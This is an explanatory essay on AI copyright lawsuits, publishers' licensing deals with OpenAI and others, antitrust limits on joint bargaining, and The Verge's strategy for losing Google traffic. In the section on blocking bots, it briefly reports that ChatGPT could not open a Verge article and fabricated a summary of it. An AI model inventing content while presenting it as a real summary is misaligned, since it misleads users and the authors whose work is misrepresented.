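The first major ruling favoured Thompson's argument. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to develop a competing legal search tool. He recognised a potential market for AI training data. MLRC's *Judge Grants Summary Judgment Against Fair Use Defense in AI Context* (2025) predicted that plaintiffs suing OpenAI would cite this finding. Bibas was willing to consider harm to a market that hadn't yet developed, so contracts like The Atlantic's would have strengthened the point.

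An appeals court upheld the result on 29 September 2026, in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But the judges emphasised that the case didn't involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool found legal material and didn't write new text. The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York.

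Two judges in California rejected the lost-fee argument in June 2025 in cases brought by book authors, for reasons that would apply however many publishers had signed licensing deals. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model was highly transformative and that the law doesn't entitle authors to a market for licensing that use. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, because Alsup had not excused its collection of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the existence of a licensing market "irrelevant" because the authors had no legal right to control it.

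However, Chhabria suggested that copyright owners could also show harm through market dilution, in which a model trained on their work floods the market with competing writing. He ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of this, but he thought AI companies would generally need to pay for training material. The news publishers suing OpenAI now rely on his reasoning and quote him to argue that news may be especially vulnerable. They calculate that OpenAI's technology could produce a million 500-word articles for about $6,800. If they win on dilution, The Atlantic's contract will have made little difference, because the theory concerns lost readers and sales rather than lost licence fees.

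The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress but doesn't decide cases, was more sympathetic to Thompson's argument in its May 2025 report on AI training. It concluded that copying without a licence should count against AI companies under the fourth factor where they can buy suitable licences, but that there is no market to harm where licensing isn't practical. On this view, every workable deal strengthens the publishers' case. The Office also supported the theory of market dilution, which the US Department of Justice attacked in its statement to the court. The department argued that a new work harms the original's market, in the sense that matters to copyright, only if it closely resembles the original's protected expression. It also told the judge that he owed the report no deference.

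Patel's 50/50 estimate looks reasonable given these mixed results. The judges disagreed about which kinds of market harm the law recognises, and they were ruling on different products. At least in their written reasons, though, they didn't decide based on their feelings about AI.

### Has a market developed?

Thompson also predicted that The Atlantic's deal would make it easier for other publishers to sign, and there are more deals now. News Corp agreed to license its content to Meta for up to $50 million a year, and the British newspaper publisher Reach signed a deal with Amazon that pays according to use, as Tobitt reported. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported another multi-year contract in November.

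The Atlantic probably deserves only a little of the credit, because several larger publishers signed with OpenAI first. If Kelly is right that training rights are disappearing from the deals, the growth is mostly in sales of current articles for AI answers. Those sales help publishers' finances, but they are weaker evidence of a market for training rights, which The Times needs for its argument about lost training fees.

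### Where the lawsuits stand

Thompson told Patel that The Atlantic might still sue other AI companies after signing with OpenAI. In February 2025, The Atlantic and Vox Media joined a group of publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, for copying their articles and reproducing or summarising them in its answers. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the parts of the case that Cohere had challenged, but she didn't decide whether Cohere's copying was fair use. It is unclear how far the case has progressed since then.

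The Times's lawsuit is further along. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to rule that both training and ChatGPT's web browsing are fair use. It also argues that publishers who hadn't blocked its browsing software had implicitly given it permission. Times employees discussed the software within days of its announcement in March 2023, but the paper took nearly a year to block it. According to PayAuthors, the publishers answer that copyright owners don't have to opt out, and that they did object, in their terms of use and through their lawsuits. They also argue that OpenAI has the burden of proving that its copying didn't harm the market.

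OpenAI has won some preliminary disputes. Its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, says that the court dismissed some claims in August and that the publishers withdrew a study in the autumn, after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November. He had not yet ruled on fair use. Even a win for the publishers might not end the case, because the Times and the Daily News group have asked him to rule only on articles that closely match text in OpenAI's or Microsoft's copies, and would leave the rest to a jury. The losing side could also appeal.

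## Why does Patel say payment leaves the moral objection standing, and what does he want publishers to do?

Patel thinks a licence fee can settle a copyright claim but doesn't resolve journalists' objection that OpenAI took their work without asking and may use it to replace them. He mostly advises publishers to stop depending on technology companies for readers, which The Verge has been trying to do since 2022.

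### The economic and moral objections

Patel drew this distinction in his interview with Thompson, after mentioning the unions' protests. He had been trying to work out why the deals made people so angry. In The Verge's transcript, he says nobody seems mad when a publisher licenses its articles to Apple News or posts on YouTube, even if the terms are worse or feel more exploitative.

Patel decided that copyright was "just an economic argument". An AI company that took work without paying has to pay for it, and the two sides can agree on conditions for any new use. The moral problem was partly that the company "just took this stuff" and partly that its technology might displace the people who made it. Patel thought OpenAI had been especially blithe about this. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had been saying that maybe some creative jobs shouldn't exist.

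Apple News is a good comparison because it raises neither part of the moral problem. Publishers choose to send Apple their articles, and Apple shows them to readers without using them to build a system that competes with the publishers' writers. The New York Times left Apple News in 2020, complaining that the service gave it little direct contact with readers, but that was a business dispute that better terms might have resolved.

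A licence provides consent, at least for future copying, but the consent comes from the publisher. In the US, an employer normally owns the copyright in articles its staff write, so Vox Media could license The Verge's archive without its journalists' permission. The deal made OpenAI's copying legitimate to Vox Media but gave the writers no more say than before.

The economic and moral objections are less separate than Patel suggested. Losing a job is an economic harm, and the unions later won some protection against it in their contracts. Sharing the licence fees with writers might have removed another grievance. But however much OpenAI pays, no publisher can promise its staff that AI won't shrink their profession.

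Patel has since made a similar argument about the public. In an April 2026 essay excerpted by Willison (2026), he blamed AI's unpopularity on "software brain", the habit of treating the world as data to be automated. He wrote that people hate AI because "It flattens them", which paying publishers wouldn't change.

### Is AI like the weather?

Thompson said he totally agreed about the gap between the economic and moral problems. He had felt it himself when he learned that Meta had trained its Llama model on a pirated copy of his 2009 book about the Cold War, chopped up in the wrong order. He called it a violation, but he thought a chief executive had to put such feelings aside. He compared AI to a rainstorm or a hurricane coming towards the industry, and said publishers should put on a raincoat or work out which new crops to plant instead of getting angry at it.

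Patel called this "the CEO answer" and asked for one from the former editor of Wired. He said people who want to regulate AI often complain that nobody learned from social media, when governments didn't restrain the platforms and publishers weren't paid properly for their work. Many people now believed they should have stopped or changed social media earlier, he said, though it was tempting to think of technology companies as "just the weather". Patel was partly reporting other people's views, but he added his own opinion that YouTube pays too little to support a news organisation, which he called a moral failure.

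Thompson conceded that weather might be the wrong comparison, because publishers have some control while a product is new. He thought Facebook's News Feed had done great damage by giving unknown sites the same prominence as established ones. Someone in Macedonia could start a site called The Verge with an extra letter and have it look just as authoritative. With AI search, he wanted to influence how the products linked to articles and how much text they showed before those decisions became fixed, so that readers wouldn't get summaries nearly as long as the stories themselves.

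Patel was right to object to the storm metaphor, since Thompson had just described negotiating with OpenAI over its links, and nobody can negotiate with a storm. Still, The Atlantic couldn't have stopped AI by refusing to sign. Patel's history lesson is more useful to legislators, or to publishers acting together, than to one magazine deciding whether to accept an offer.

### Why publishers don't bargain together

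Thompson said antitrust law prevented him from negotiating jointly with Jim Bankoff of Vox Media. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts almost always treat price-fixing as illegal, whatever the reason for it. If the two men had agreed to reject any offer below a certain price, their companies could have been liable as a cartel, even though OpenAI was far larger than either. Publishers that negotiate separately can't threaten a joint refusal, and because they keep their terms secret, they can't easily tell whether their price is fair.

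American songwriters and music publishers license their work together through two collecting societies, ASCAP and BMI, but these operate under court-supervised settlements with the US government.

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, introduced in Congress in 2021, would have given news publishers an exemption from antitrust law. Its later versions would have let publishers with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees negotiate together with the largest platforms over the use of their content, or jointly withhold it. Many could also have gone to arbitration if talks failed.

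The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in September 2022. That December its supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but Meta threatened to remove news from Facebook, and congressional leaders left it out. The committee approved a new version in June 2023. Neither version got a vote in the full Senate, and the second lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill might not have helped much with OpenAI in 2024, because OpenAI was probably too small to be covered. It was aimed at Google and Facebook, and applied only to companies worth more than $550 billion or platforms with at least a billion monthly users. It would have been more useful against Google, which publishers find much harder to refuse.

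Thompson gave another reason joint bargaining is difficult. A consortium would presumably divide the money by the number of words each member contributed, but The Times probably thinks its words are worth more than other publishers'. The strongest publishers therefore have a reason to stay out, which would leave the group without some of the articles AI companies most want. To use a different formula, members would have to agree on whose journalism was worth more.

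Publishers can cooperate on things other than price. The SPUR Coalition, for example, is developing a standard for tracking how AI systems use publishers' content. Its technical lead said in September 2026 that the group was talking to Google, Meta and OpenAI but that none had committed to adopting it, according to Digiday's *Publishers are rebuilding their newsrooms for the post-Google era*.

A publisher can also block AI companies' bots on its own. Danielle Coffey, who runs the trade group News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that publishers were finally creating the scarcity needed to raise the value of their work, with help from companies such as Cloudflare and TollBit.

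The Verge was already blocking ChatGPT's browsing tool in May 2024. Patel discovered this when he asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his own articles. It couldn't open the page, so it made up a summary, as Willison noted five days before Vox Media announced its deal. Blocking can keep a publisher's articles out of a chatbot's answers, but the chatbot can still misrepresent them.

### Google Zero

Patel's own remedy doesn't require other publishers to agree. He uses "Google Zero" to mean the point when a publisher stops getting traffic from Google. In *Google Zero is here*, he explained that this would be so serious because Google's search engine sends websites their visitors, developers build the sites to work in its Chrome browser, and its advertising technology turns the visits into money.

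Patel told Thompson that publishers get about 30% of their traffic from Google, and that this share was falling or moving from some publishers to others. Each publisher would eventually have to ask whether it would still have a business without Google.

By 2026 Patel and his Vergecast co-host were discussing publishers that might block Google's crawler altogether. The notes for that episode, The Verge's *You can’t ignore Google Zero anymore*, describe the old arrangement, in which Google indexed websites and sent them visitors in return, as apparently dead. Google also introduced an AI-powered search box that year. Its head of search, Liz Reid, called it the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years, in a clip broadcast in WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*

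Google still sends publishers traffic. In July 2025, search brought them nearly three times as many visitors as social media, according to Axios' *Publishers race against Google Zero doomsday clock* (2025). But publishers can lose a lot of money well before search traffic reaches zero, and Axios reported that they didn't think they could rely on AI licensing deals, which typically last two to five years.

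Some executives now plan for a complete loss of search traffic anyway. Roger Lynch, Condé Nast's chief executive, has told his teams to assume it will be zero. Patel recommended Lynch's interview with the journalist Peter Kafka to Decoder's listeners in *Condé Nast CEO Roger Lynch on AI, the Met Gala*.

Thompson thought The Atlantic would survive because subscriptions already provided most of its revenue. After ChatGPT came out, his staff examined the 100 most common Google queries that led people to the magazine, plus a random sample of rarer ones, and asked whether each would disappear if people had a perfect chatbot. Someone searching for "The Atlantic" would still want the magazine, but someone asking about the meaning of life, which used to lead to an Arthur Brooks article, might be happy with the chatbot's answer.

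The staff predicted that traffic would fall much more steeply than subscriptions. Thompson gave no percentages, and the forecast depended on the staff's judgement of each query. It may also underestimate the fall in subscriptions. People who search for The Atlantic by name have already heard of it, perhaps because Google once sent them there after a more general search. If those first visits stop, fewer people may search for the magazine by name a few years later.

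Thompson acknowledged some of this. He expected a loss of readers to affect subscriptions and advertising, and thought it might make journalists less keen to write. But he said the magazine would be in a decent spot "as long as it's Google one, not Google zero".

### What The Verge has done

Patel explained his approach in early 2024, a few months before the OpenAI deal, when the YouTuber Hank Green interviewed him on Patel's podcast. Patel (2024), in *Guest host Hank Green makes Nilay Patel explain*, said that getting traffic from a platform was fairly easy but building an audience was hard. He argued that platforms don't want any publisher to become popular enough to demand higher rates, and that they can always turn to an "infinite supply of teenage creators" instead.

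The Verge redesigned its site in 2022 to make it worth visiting directly. It added quick posts, short items written for people who come to the homepage rather than arrive from Google. Patel reckoned the site would be fine if each reader visited one more time a day. He also wanted his reporters to stop giving their best material to Twitter and write it in "the text box that pays us money".

The Verge had no paywall at that point. In December 2024 it introduced a metered paywall, which lets people read a few articles before they have to subscribe, but kept its homepage, quick posts, core news stories and live blogs free, according to Subscription Insider's *The Verge Adds a Subscription with Metered Paywall*.

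In July 2025 The Verge let readers follow particular journalists and topics, and announced more newsletters, including a free daily one. Its publisher, Helen Havlak, said in the press release, "Google Zero is here, and the only currency that matters is direct loyal audience" (The Verge, 2025). Patel wrote that month that newsletters were just another kind of direct traffic, and that "I don’t intend to ever rely on someone else’s distribution ever again", as quoted by Willison.

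Guaglione (2026), in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*, reported in October that The Verge had also spent two years replacing generalists with specialists on the team responsible for finding readers. One specialist uses newsletters to attract readers and turn them into regulars. Two work on platforms and community, and an analyst studies what anonymous visitors, registered users and subscribers read.

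The published figures are encouraging but incomplete:

- More than 55,000 people visited The Verge daily in 2024, according to Sciaudone, in *Vox Media Leans Into Audience Engagement, Big Name Podcasts*, and more than 90% of early subscribers chose an annual plan.
- The site met its subscriber goals for 2025, with 85% choosing annual plans, as Patel (2025), in *The Verge subscription turns one*, announced. He listed eight reporters and editors who had joined that year.

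Patel didn't say what the goals were or how many subscribers the site had. His post came out just as the first annual plans were due for renewal, so it was too early to know how many people would stay. Havlak said most of The Verge's money still came from advertising in 2026, and a drop in casual visitors would reduce that income even if every subscriber renewed.

The Verge also has to find new readers before it can make them loyal, which is presumably why it still employs platform specialists. The New York Times is putting more effort into being found through AI. Digiday reported that the Times appointed its head of technical search optimisation to a new role overseeing AI and "off-platform discovery". The Times may reach people who would never visit a homepage, but it would also depend on another set of technology companies.

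Patel's strategy also cannot stop a newsroom's owner from taking licensing money, though a loyal readership makes that money less necessary. Vox Media licensed The Verge's archive to OpenAI while the site was building its direct audience.

### Dow Jones and Reuters

Patel asked Almar Latour, the chief executive of Dow Jones, similar questions in a March 2025 interview, *Dow Jones CEO Almar Latour on AI, press freedom, and the future*. Dow Jones publishes The Wall Street Journal. Its parent company, News Corp, had signed with OpenAI and was suing Perplexity, an AI search company. Patel asked whether the AI deals were bringing in enough money to invest in the newsroom. Latour said he didn't tie investment to any individual deal.

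Latour said publishers had once made their work free and taken "scraps from search engines", and he didn't want to repeat that mistake with AI. He preferred commercial agreements but would go to court where he couldn't get one. When Patel asked whether the reported $250 million was enough to set the market rate, Latour said he cared less about a single sum than about a lasting system in which AI companies recognised the value of information whenever they used it. He wouldn't say how he would judge the OpenAI deal's success.

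Patel also asked about blocking Google, which he called the nuclear question. Latour said this was "not on my radar", but agreed that Dow Jones had to offer readers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Dow Jones had an advantage there because it also sells specialist data to businesses. Patel had pointed out earlier that traders will pay for information they can act on, while an ordinary reader can open TikTok instead.

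Dow Jones seems more relaxed than Patel about who delivers its journalism. Scott Havens, Dow Jones's chief growth officer, was asked in 2026 whether readers might reach the Journal through a chatbot. He said they might read it "through OpenAI, Anthropic or whatever", according to an article excerpted in *How Dow Jones decides what AI can access* (Roush, 2026).

Licensing is even less strange for Reuters, a wire service whose reporting other publications have paid to use since the nineteenth century. In The Verge's *Reuters is ready to stand up for the press* (2025), Patel introduced his interview with Reuters president Paul Bascobert by explaining that Bascobert sees AI licensing as an extension of that business. But newspapers license Reuters stories to publish them, while an AI company with training rights can use them to build a system that writes its own stories. Reuters' licensing history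 therefore does more to ease Patel's worry about dependence than to ease the journalists' fear of being replaced.
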